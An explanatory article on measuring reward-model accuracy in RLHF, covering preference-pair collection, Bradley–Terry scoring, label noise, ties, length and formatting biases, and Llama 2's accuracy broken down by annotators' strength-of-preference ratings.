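# Reward-model accuracy by strength of preference, ties and surface features

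## What reward-model accuracy measures and how it can be divided

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on human choices between answers, then use it in place of human graders, since people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. The wider procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT.

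The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Developers tend to publish one percentage for a whole test set. That percentage combines comparisons in which almost any careful reader would pick the same answer with others that could have gone either way. A choice also counts as correct when the model picked the right answer only because it was longer or had tidier formatting. Researchers therefore divide test sets into slices, subsets of comparisons that share a property, and measure accuracy on each slice separately.

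### Collecting preference pairs

Reward-model accuracy is measured on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the preferred answer. An annotator sees a request, say for a soup recipe, with two answers that usually come from language models, and picks one. Many projects also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Whether annotators can report a tie depends on the scale they are given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice.

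For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), NVIDIA's dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues had three to five annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three closest ratings, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. The rounded average can be zero even though no annotator chose it. For example, ratings of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair is labelled "equally good". Wang and colleagues published such pairs but did not use them to train reward models.

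Developers can label some pairs without a human vote. In mathematics, as Lambert notes, they can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and use the answer key to label them.

Even when annotators give more detail, most developers keep only the direction of the preference, labeling one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices show which fruit the person prefers in each pair, but not which of the two preferences is stronger.

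### From pairs to scores

The standard way to turn choices into scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

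$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A score gap of 1 corresponds to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap matters: adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself. And since both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, the comparisons never fix how a score on one prompt relates to a score on another.

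To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

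which training minimises on average over the dataset. With a gap of 2 in the right direction the loss is 0.13. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 with a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. The correction is therefore largest where the model confidently contradicts the label.

This loss does not account for how strongly the annotator preferred one response. At the same score gap, a pair the annotator found nearly tied changes the weights as much as a pair with an obvious winner. Strength can still affect training indirectly through repeated judgements. If ten people judged the same pair and seven chose A, the loss over those ten labels would be lowest at a gap of $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85. For a 9–1 vote, it would be lowest at about 2.2. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once. Any information about strength then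 has to come from how the model generalises across different pairs.

Developers use reward-model scores mainly in two ways. In Best-of-N, the policy (the language model trained or steered using the scores) writes N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores within a prompt, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on their size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use.

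### Pairwise accuracy and the mix of pairs

Pairwise accuracy tests the order alone. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, count the test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score and divide by the number of all pairs:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r_\theta(x,y_c) > r_\theta(x,y_r)}{\text{number of pairs in the test}}.$$

Pairwise accuracy counts a correct ranking the same whether the preferred answer scores 0.01 or 5 points higher, and random scores reach 50%. Malik and colleagues mostly test whether a reward model scores the one correct answer above three others, where chance is 25%, so percentages from their benchmark are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

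A model's overall score on a benchmark also depends on how the benchmark's designers weight its parts. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark RewardBench, weights most subsets by their number of prompts. It raises the weight of mathematics to equal that of code and counts a group of older preference datasets at half the weight of the other sections. These choices are reasonable, but different ones could change how the models rank.

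The mix of easy and hard pairs acts as a weighting too, and usually nobody has chosen it. Take a test in which half the pairs have a clear winner and half are near-ties, pairs whose answers people judge almost equally good but which still carry a winner label. Model A scores 90% on the clear pairs and 52% on the near-ties. Model B scores 80% and 62%. Both average 71%. If $p$ is the share of clear pairs, the overall accuracy of either model is $p$ times its clear-pair score plus $(1-p)$ times its near-tie score, and the ranking turns on $p$:

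| Share of clear pairs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82.4% | 76.4% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 59.6% | 65.6% |

The two models are the same in every row. When a developer collects new pairs from two versions of one strong model, the answers are often close in quality, so the pairs may fall near the bottom row. A published test that compares a strong model's answers with a weak model's falls nearer the top.

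The divided scores still need interpretation. Model B's 62% on near-ties could reflect a better ability to distinguish quality. It could equally come from a bias that B shares with the annotators, such as favoring the longer answer when the two seem similar in quality. Noise in the labels also limits how high any model could score on near-ties. Model A's 52% is barely above chance, which might be a weakness or might be appropriate for answers that hardly differ.

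### Four meanings of "margin"

Sorting pairs into clear ones and near-ties requires a measure of how far apart the two answers are. Researchers use at least four such measures, and "margin" can refer to any of them.

One measure of preference strength is the annotator's own rating. Lambert describes a variant of the training loss that subtracts a margin, the difference between the two answers' ratings, from the gap between the model's scores, so the model must separate the answers by more. If people gave the chosen answer 5 points and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another variant, which multiplies the loss by the margin. There, the margin is 1 for two answers on the same quality level, 3 for adjacent levels (such as good and normal) and 10 for a good answer against a bad one.

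Another kind of margin is the split of votes, which among four annotators can be 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. It differs from rated strength because a vote can be unanimous when all four annotators find one answer only slightly better. Votes can also split when preferences are strong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, set apart the pairs on which some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. Ratings for such pairs can average out to no preference. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly treat stated strength and agreement among annotators as separate, noisy signals.

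The reward model's own score gap is a different kind of quantity, because computing it involves no human judgement. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses "margin" in this sense, for the gap between the scores implied by a language model that learned directly from preference pairs. The software company Hugging Face uses the word both ways for the same training library. In its *Reward Modeling* guide, the margin is a dataset column containing the difference between the two answers' ratings, while in its *TRL documentation*, "rewards/margins" is the average gap between the model's own scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calls the model's score gap "preference strength", although most readers would expect that term to describe people's preferences.

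Finally, the designer of a test can create a quality gap between the two answers in a pair. For RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues took answers with existing ratings and paired those rated 10 with those rated 1 for an easy subset, 9 with 2 to 5 for a medium one, and 7 or 8 with 5 or 6 for a hard one. Liu and colleagues instead introduced errors. In one of their pairs, the correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement".

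That pair shows why slices made with different margins are not comparable. One answer is true and the other false, so the pair has a definite winner by the designer's standard. A physicist would probably rate the true answer much better. Four annotators without physics might see two nearly identical sentences, call the difference slight and split 2–2. The pair would then count as a clear preference in one test and a near-tie in another, so 60% accuracy on "hard pairs" would measure a different ability in each. *RM-Bench* uses "hard" in another sense, for comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, whatever the size of the error.

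Another problem with dividing pairs by the model's own score gap is that the slices differ between models. Model A and model B have small gaps on different pairs, so their accuracies on small-gap pairs come from different tests. This division is still useful for checking whether one model is right more often when its scores are further apart.

Human ratings are also hard to compare across datasets. Wang and colleagues hired annotators through two vendors, and one group's ratings clustered around "better" while the other's clustered near the middle of the scale. They suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the second group may have had easier prompts, so the answers differed less. In either case, "slightly better" may not represent the same difference in both groups.

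### Ties, surface features and label noise

A tie is a pair of responses that people label as equally good or that a designer has made equally good. In an example from Malik and colleagues, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. In a near-tie, the responses are almost equally good, but one is labelled the winner. For example, an annotator who has to choose between two equally warm and clear thank-you notes may take the one with the slightly better closing line. The training data record that choice in the same way as a choice between a good note and an insulting one.

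Surface features are properties such as length, formatting or tone that can change while quality stays the same. For example, a pancake recipe can give the same ingredients and steps in a paragraph or a numbered list. If the user asked for a list, though, the format is part of the quality and doesn't count as a surface feature.

A surface feature is spurious when it predicts the labels without being the reason one answer is better. Suppose the correct answers in a set of walking directions are usually longer, because the people who knew the way also mentioned landmarks. A model that has learned only to favour length will do well on this set but fail when the longer directions are wrong. Moya and colleagues formalise this by splitting an answer's features into a core part, which the preference depends on, and a spurious part, which only correlates with the preference in the training data.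 *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a causal version of the requirement, in which changing the length of a mathematical solution should not change its score if its quality stays the same.

Moya and colleagues also use this split to define a tie more narrowly, as two answers with identical core features and different spurious ones. The two layouts of the pancake recipe are a tie under this definition, but "red" and "green" are not, because they differ in content. A model could pass a test built from one kind of tie and fail a test built from the other.

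Label noise means labels that differ from what careful, repeated judgement would give. For example, an annotator near the end of a shift might skim two bread recipes, miss that one calls for a cup of salt, and mark it as better, but reverse the label on a second reading. Disagreement between annotators is not always a sign of noise, because two people can prefer different answers without either making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues include a pair of answers, one of 356 words and one of 53, on whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace. Someone who wants factors to weigh may prefer the long answer, and someone who wants a quick reply may prefer the short one. Zhang and colleagues argue that much disagreement in preference data is of this sort or comes from prompts that leave the task unclear. More careful reading would not remove such disagreement, and a single label on such a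 pair mostly reflects which annotator was asked.

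## What noise and ties do to an accuracy score: the mathematics

A test of a reward model counts agreements between the model and a set of labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Suppose that on one slice the model scores the truly better answer higher with probability $a$, its true accuracy, and that a share $\eta$ of the labels name the wrong answer. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured accuracy $m$ is

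$$m = a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(a - \tfrac12\right).$$

The second form shows that wrong labels move every score toward 50%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82% when 10% of the labels are wrong and 58% when 40% are. When half are wrong ($\eta = 0.5$), the labels carry no information and every model scores 50%.

Solving for true accuracy gives $a = (m-\eta)/(1-2\eta)$. Take a measured 55.3% on near-ties, a figure from a real test on human comparisons:

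| Share of wrong labels | True accuracy behind a measured 55.3% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 58.8% |
| 30% | 63.3% |
| 40% | 76.5% |
| 44.7% | 100% |

A model barely better than chance and a perfect model can both produce this score, so a low score on near-ties is not enough by itself to determine whether the model or the labels are bad.

Even with a good estimate of $\eta$, the corrected accuracy is imprecise when $\eta$ is high, which is when the correction matters most. On a slice of 500 pairs, a measured accuracy of 55.3% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. At $\eta = 0.40$ the correction multiplies that error by five, so the corrected estimate of 76.5% has a standard error of about 11 points. Changing $\eta$ from 0.38 to 0.42 raises the estimate from 72% to 83%.

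Independence is also a strong assumption. If the model and the annotators both lean toward longer answers, they will tend to be wrong on the same pairs, and the test counts each shared mistake as a success. Suppose the model and the labels are each wrong on 40% of pairs. They agree on 52% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, 100% if they are wrong on exactly the same pairs, and 20% if their mistakes never coincide.

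### What repeated annotation adds

With one label per pair, nothing in the data separates $a$ from $\eta$. A second independent label does. If each annotator is wrong at rate $\eta$, two annotators agree with probability $g = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$, which gives

$$\eta = \tfrac12\left(1 - \sqrt{2g-1}\right).$$

Agreement of 68% implies that 20% of single labels are wrong, and agreement of 52% implies 40%. At these error rates, the model that scored 55.3% has a true accuracy of 58.8% and 76.5%, respectively. If the error rate varies from pair to pair, the average error rate is somewhat higher than the formula gives for the same agreement. Extra votes make labels more accurate. When single votes are wrong 40% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 32% of the time and a majority of 25 about 15%. Repeated labelling cannot expose a mistake that annotators share. If all of them favour the longer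 answer, they agree with each other and $\eta$ looks small.

In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared pairs of images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The panel was unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Coin flips would have given 6.25%, 31.25% and 62.5%, so the designers do share some taste, but one changed vote would have reversed the label on nearly half the pairs. The same arithmetic applies to votes on text.

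Zhu and colleagues calculate from these splits that a single designer matches the panel's majority on 74.1% of pairs, and they use that figure as a ceiling for models. They describe it as one designer against the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. In a 3–2 split, removing one of the three majority votes leaves a 2–2 tie. If such ties count as half a match, a designer matches the other four only about 60% of the time. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports both kinds of ceiling for people's judgements of faces, with an upper bound from an average that includes the participant's own judgements and a lower bound from an average that excludes them.

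The second ceiling in *TASTE*, 76.7%, assumes that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and half of the 3–2 pairs. It is a useful reference point, but a model could exceed it. If 60% of all designers would prefer image A, then A wins 60% of the 3–2 splits, and a model that picked the image most designers prefer would beat chance on those pairs. The accompanying advice to report accuracy separately for each vote split, with the ceiling beside it, is sound.

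Five votes can also help show why people disagree. More votes help if people share a weak preference obscured by noise, but camps with different tastes need separate labels. Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random voting would produce a cycle in 21.1% of their prompts, and a mixture of unrelated tastes should produce more. They found cycles in 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and concluded that the designers share one weak ordering with individual noise. This conclusion goes a little too far, because two camps with exactly opposite rankings would produce no cycles, since the larger camp would win every comparison.

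### The noise ceiling under Bradley–Terry labels

If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, they are noisier when the two answers are closer in quality. A judge who always picks the better answer agrees with a single label with probability $\sigma(|\Delta|)$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap between the answers. No model can have a higher expected accuracy, because the better answer is always the more likely label. This ceiling is about 55% for a gap of 0.2, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. The measured 55.3% would match the ceiling on a slice where every true gap was 0.21.

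In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe how annotators must behave for this to hold. They assume that each answer has a fixed true value, which each annotator misjudges by some personal amount. If the difference between an annotator's two misjudgements follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve. For most of their argument, they need only the weaker assumption that the chance of a correct label rises from 50% toward 100% as the true gap grows. That assumption is enough to imply a low ceiling on accuracy for near-ties, but the exact percentages depend on the logistic curve.

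The average ceiling on accuracy for a whole test depends on the spread of its true gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero, a perfect judge agrees with 67.5% of the labels when the standard deviation is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. Sun and colleagues give both figures but connect them to the spread of individual answers' values, when they actually apply to the spread of the gaps. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model differed from the noiseless ones, so a perfect ranking would have matched only 66.4%. With human data, nobody observes the true gaps, so a ceiling has to be estimated from repeated votes or an assumed distribution.

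### When wrong labels leave the ranking intact

Errors in test labels lower the score, but errors in training labels might do more harm by teaching the model to rank responses in the wrong order, depending on where the errors fall.

Let $p$ be the probability that a careful judge prefers answer A to answer B. If something then flips each label at random with probability $\eta$, the probability of a label for A becomes

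$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, $\tilde p$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$, so a model that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible still picks the right answer in every pair, but with smaller reward gaps. With 20% flips, a 90% preference becomes 74%, and the best-fitting gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A 60% preference becomes 56%, and its gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24.

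*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for reward models. It also proves that a reward with the right order is enough for the policy trained on it to improve on its starting point. Both results assume unlimited data. In the paper's finite-data experiment, a network learned from 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits to prefer the larger digit. With the standard logistic loss, its accuracy fell from 89.8% without added flips to 58.3% with 40% flips. With a loss that limits the penalty on any one pair, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 70.8%.

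We would expect this drop from the algebra. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), on reinforcement learning from comparisons, shows that flipping labels at random with probability $\eta$ multiplies the average training signal by $1-2\eta$ without reducing the variance of each label. At 40% flips, the signal is a fifth as large, so averaging out the noise takes roughly 25 times as many labels. Random noise does not change the best ranking, but a developer with a fixed dataset may not have enough labels to find it.

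Flip rates that vary from pair to pair are often harmless too. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves for two-way classification in general that the best decision for each item stays the same when flip rates differ between items, as long as each rate is below one half and the same in both directions. This covers an annotator who makes more mistakes on subtle pairs. The proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. A simpler model may have to compromise between pairs, so label errors on some pairs can affect how it ranks others.

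The guarantee fails when flips favour one side. Suppose 60% of careful judges prefer a short answer to a long one, and hurried annotators flip 30% of the votes for the short answer but none of the votes for the long one. The short answer then gets $0.6 \times 0.7 = 42\%$ of the labels. The model that best fits these labels ranks the long answer higher, even though the flip rate is below one half. If the annotators had flipped 30% of the votes for each answer, the short answer would have stayed ahead with 54%.

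It also fails when the flip rate exceeds one half on some group of pairs. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers answers from GPT-4 to answers from an older model. That annotator is wrong on every pair where the older model's answer is better, so their theorem does not cover this example. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a similar case. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased teacher labels pairs using slightly different weights. The teacher mislabels more pairs as its weights move further from the true ones. It mislabels close pairs first, because a small error in the weights can reverse only a small difference in true reward. Collecting more labels from the same teacher does not help, because it makes the same mistakes each time.

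Unequal noise can change the order of preference strengths even when every pair keeps its winner. A pair with a 90% preference and 40% flips ends up with a label share of 58%, while a pair with a 70% preference and 10% flips ends up with 66%, so the stronger preference looks weaker. Menon and colleagues show that the order is preserved if noise is highest near ties and falls steadily as preferences become clearer. Tired or careless annotators may come close to that pattern, but annotators who reward length do not, because their errors depend on which answer is longer as well as on how close the pair is.

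### Equal answers: discriminative ability and specificity

So far, one answer in every pair has been better than the other. To cover ties as well, *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces accuracy with two quantities. Discriminative ability $D$ is the chance that a truly better answer gets the higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers get the same score.

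If $t$ is the share of pairs with equal answers, and a model is correct on such a pair only when its two scores are equal, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-t)\,D + t\cdot\text{specificity}.$$

Most benchmarks leave out equal pairs, so $t = 0$, accuracy equals discriminative ability, and specificity has no effect. Specificity still has no effect if equal pairs are included but annotators must pick a winner and do so at random, because any model will agree with half of those labels on average. With $D = 95\%$ and a third of the pairs equal, measured accuracy is 80% whether the model gives equal answers the same score or very different ones.

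Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a reward model can order unequal answers perfectly and still separate equal ones. Let true quality $u$ take whole-number values, so that answers fall into classes, and let the reward be

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + n(y),$$

where $s$ is the size of one quality step, $d$ is a constant and $n(y)$ is a bias that depends on the answer, perhaps on its tone. Assume that the bias is always smaller than $s/2$ in either direction. If answer A is at least one class above answer B, quality puts A ahead by at least $s$. The two biases together can take back less than $s$, so A always scores higher and discriminative ability is 100%. If A and B are in the same class, the quality terms cancel and the whole score gap is $n(A) - n(B)$. That is almost never exactly zero, so specificity is 0%.

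A tolerance softens the requirement of identical scores. Let $\varepsilon$ be a fraction of the quality step, and treat any smaller score gap as a tie. Suppose also that the bias is uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The difference between two such biases, in units of $s$, has a triangular distribution from $-1$ to $1$. For answers one class apart the gap is 1 plus that difference, and it fails to exceed $\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon^2/2$. For equal answers the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. Hence

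$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon).$$

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59.3% |
| 1/3 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.9 | 59.5% | 99% | 79.3% |

The average, $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon - \tfrac34\varepsilon^2$, peaks at $5/6$ when $\varepsilon = 2/3$, so no tolerance does better with the raw scores. Rounding the scores can do better. If there are just two classes, good and bad, a threshold halfway between them gives every good answer one score and every bad answer another, and both quantities reach 100%. However, this requires knowing where the halfway point lies for each prompt.

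These numbers depend on the assumptions that quality comes in discrete steps, the reward rises linearly with quality, and the bias has the same spread in every class and never reaches half a step. Viswanathan and colleagues also analyze normally distributed bias, which makes perfect ordering impossible. If the standard deviation of the bias is half a quality step, the raw scores order 92% of adjacent-class pairs correctly at zero tolerance. At a tolerance of half a step, discriminative ability is 76% and specificity is 52%. The larger restriction is that the theory has no near-ties. Two answers are either equal or a full step apart, so the results apply to true ties but reveal little about pairs with a small but real difference.

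### What a forced choice does to ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no near-ties problem, since gaps can be as small as one likes, but it has no way to represent a verdict of "equally good". P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added one in 1967. In their version the probability that a judge picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}} = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta),$$

where $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ and $\theta \ge 1$ is the tie parameter. The probability for B has the same form with the roles swapped, and what remains is the probability of a tie. One can think of a judge who perceives the true gap plus some logistic noise and names a winner only if the result is larger than $\log\theta$ in either direction. At $\theta = 1$ the threshold is zero, ties vanish and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model returns. For two equally good answers the chance of a tie is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$,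 which is one third at $\theta = 2$ and two thirds at $\theta = 5$.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, ask what happens when people judge in this way but the form has no tie button. They assume that annotators settle ties by a coin flip, so A receives its own share of the labels plus half of the ties. An ordinary reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind learns the gap

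$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so forced choices make preferences look weaker than they are. At $\theta = 5$ the effect is considerable:

| True gap | Chance of a tie | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 38% | 1.30 |
| 4 | 8% | 3.08 |

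A gap shrinks by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, about 0.96 here. Small gaps shrink the most in proportion, losing nearly half their size. The order of the answers does not change, so pairwise accuracy is unaffected in theory, but uses that depend on the size of the scores, such as reinforcement learning, are affected.

Liu, Ge and Zhu propose subtracting the distortion during training. On Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, this raised a very small language model's test accuracy from 53.3% to 60.4%. The gain is puzzling because the distortion preserves order, so removing it should not improve the ordering. The improvement presumably comes from how the changed loss behaves on limited data, and it is weak evidence that the tie model describes these annotators.

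The coin-flip assumption matters because ties that annotators break by habit can reverse the learned preferences, whereas random tie-breaking only weakens them. Suppose that annotators who see a tie always choose the longer answer. If A is longer, it gets all of the ties, its share of the labels becomes $\sigma(\Delta + \log\theta)$, and the learned gap is $\Delta + \log\theta$. At $\theta = 5$, length alone adds 1.61 points, so a shorter answer that is truly better by 1 point is ranked below the longer one.

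### Sorting pairs by a noisy rating

The ratings used to sort pairs by preference strength also contain errors. A pair can be in the "much better" slice because one answer really is much better, or because an annotator overrated a moderate difference. Extreme ratings include more than their share of these overestimates, so the true differences are smaller on average than the rated ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

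In the simplest case the rating equals the true gap plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. The average true gap among pairs with rating $R$ is then

$$E[\Delta \mid R] = \lambda R, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\Delta)}{\operatorname{var}(\Delta)+\operatorname{var}(\text{error})}.$$

If gaps and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, $\lambda$ is one half. Pairs rated 3 then have an average true gap of 1.5, so a second annotator would also rate them 1.5 on average. Pairs rated 0 are not all ties, since their true gaps have an average size of 0.56, compared with 0.80 for all pairs.

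This affects accuracy by slice in two opposing ways. Each slice mixes pairs of quite different true strength, so a model's true accuracy varies less between slices than it would with perfect sorting. But the rating also determines the winner label, which is more likely to be wrong when the rating is small. In the example, 24% of the labels are wrong at a rating of 1, 8% at 2 and 2% at 3. By the noise formula, a model with a true accuracy of 80% in every slice would have measured accuracies of 66%, 75% and 79%. Measured accuracy can therefore rise with the rating even if the model handles close and clear pairs equally well.

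Averaging several ratings reduces the problem. In the same example, $\lambda$ rises from 0.50 with one rating to 0.75 with three and 0.83 with five. The correlation between two independent ratings of the same pairs estimates $\lambda$ for a single rating, as long as nobody has filtered the ratings for agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* keeps the three closest ratings for each pair, so they would look more reliable than they are. A cleaner design sorts the pairs by one annotator's ratings and takes the winner labels from another's. An overestimate that puts a pair in a slice then cannot also decide which answer counts as correct.

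## Accuracy on human comparisons sorted by strength of preference

Published tables of reward-model accuracy by strength rating seem to be rare. The most detailed early one is in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which gives the accuracy of two reward models at each step of a four-step scale. Meta trained both for the chat versions of its Llama 2 language models.

### Llama 2's accuracy at each rating

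Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the chat model and picked one. They then rated the chosen answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". An annotator who saw no difference still had to pick a winner, so the last category consists of near-ties. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing.

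Some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged safety, under separate guidelines, because the two can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might be helpful to the person who asked for them. Meta trained one reward model for each criterion and tested both models on both kinds of comparison:

| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Overall |
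|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

In every row, accuracy falls with each step down in strength of preference. The safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5% on safety pairs combines near-perfect accuracy on clear pairs with accuracy little better than chance on the closest ones.

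Touvron and colleagues do not give the number of pairs at each rating. But if the average counts every pair equally, the safety model's overall accuracy of 64.5% implies that at least 56% of the safety pairs are in the two weakest categories.

As the chat models improved, annotators more often saw two good answers, and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings rose sharply from batch to batch. A reward model's overall accuracy would therefore have fallen even if its accuracy at each rating had stayed the same.

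### What the clear pairs show about the criterion

On the helpfulness pairs where annotators rated one response "significantly better", the safety model's accuracy is 64.6% and the helpfulness model's is 80.7%. Both models are tested on the same labels, so label noise cannot explain the 16-point difference. The safety model has learned a different criterion, and many clear differences in helpfulness have little to do with safety.

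On the closest helpfulness pairs, the difference in accuracy between a model trained to judge safety and one trained to judge helpfulness shrinks to 2.5 points, so a test made up only of near-ties would barely distinguish them. Clear pairs are easy for a model with the right criterion, so they are useful for checking whether a model has it.

The helpfulness model does much better outside its own domain. It scores 89.9% on the clearest safety pairs, only 4.4 points behind the safety model. The training data probably explain part of this asymmetry. Meta trained the helpfulness model on a substantial amount of safety data, while helpfulness data made up only about 10% of the safety model's training data. Unsafe answers may also tend to look bad by ordinary standards, for instance because they are abusive, so a model can reject them without having learned much about safety.

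### Why accuracy falls on close pairs

Touvron and colleagues attribute the decline to annotators' subjectivity and to the subtle details that separate similar answers. They say annotators agreed with each other more often on distinct answers than on similar ones, but they give no figures, so it is hard to know how much of the decline comes from noisy labels and how much from the model.

The noise formula from the previous section at least shows what a pure noise explanation would require. Suppose that all labels on "significantly better" pairs are right and that each model is equally good at every rating. The safety model's true accuracy on safety pairs is then 94.3% throughout, the helpfulness model's on helpfulness pairs is 80.7%, and wrong labels account for the whole decline. The necessary error rates are:

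| Rating | Wrong labels, safety pairs | Wrong labels, helpfulness pairs | Implied agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 20% | 22% | 66–68% |
| Slightly better | 32% | 32% | 56% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 44% | 42% | 51% |

The two columns of error rates are very similar, even though they come from different models, guidelines and test pairs. This is consistent with each step on the scale corresponding to a typical amount of label noise. But the two models' skill could also decline in the same proportion as answers get closer in quality, so the match is only suggestive.

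Meta could have checked the figures in the last column. Agreement of 51% on the weakest pairs is believable, since the annotators had said they were unsure, but 56% on "slightly better" pairs seems low for people following detailed guidelines. If two annotators instead agreed on 68% of the "slightly better" safety pairs, about 20% of the labels would be wrong and the safety model's true accuracy on those pairs would be about 76%. That is still well below 94.3%, so label noise could explain only part of the decline.

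Some evidence suggests that the models' own limitations also lowered accuracy. Meta found that accuracy was still rising with larger reward models and more training data, so its models had not yet reached the limit set by noise.

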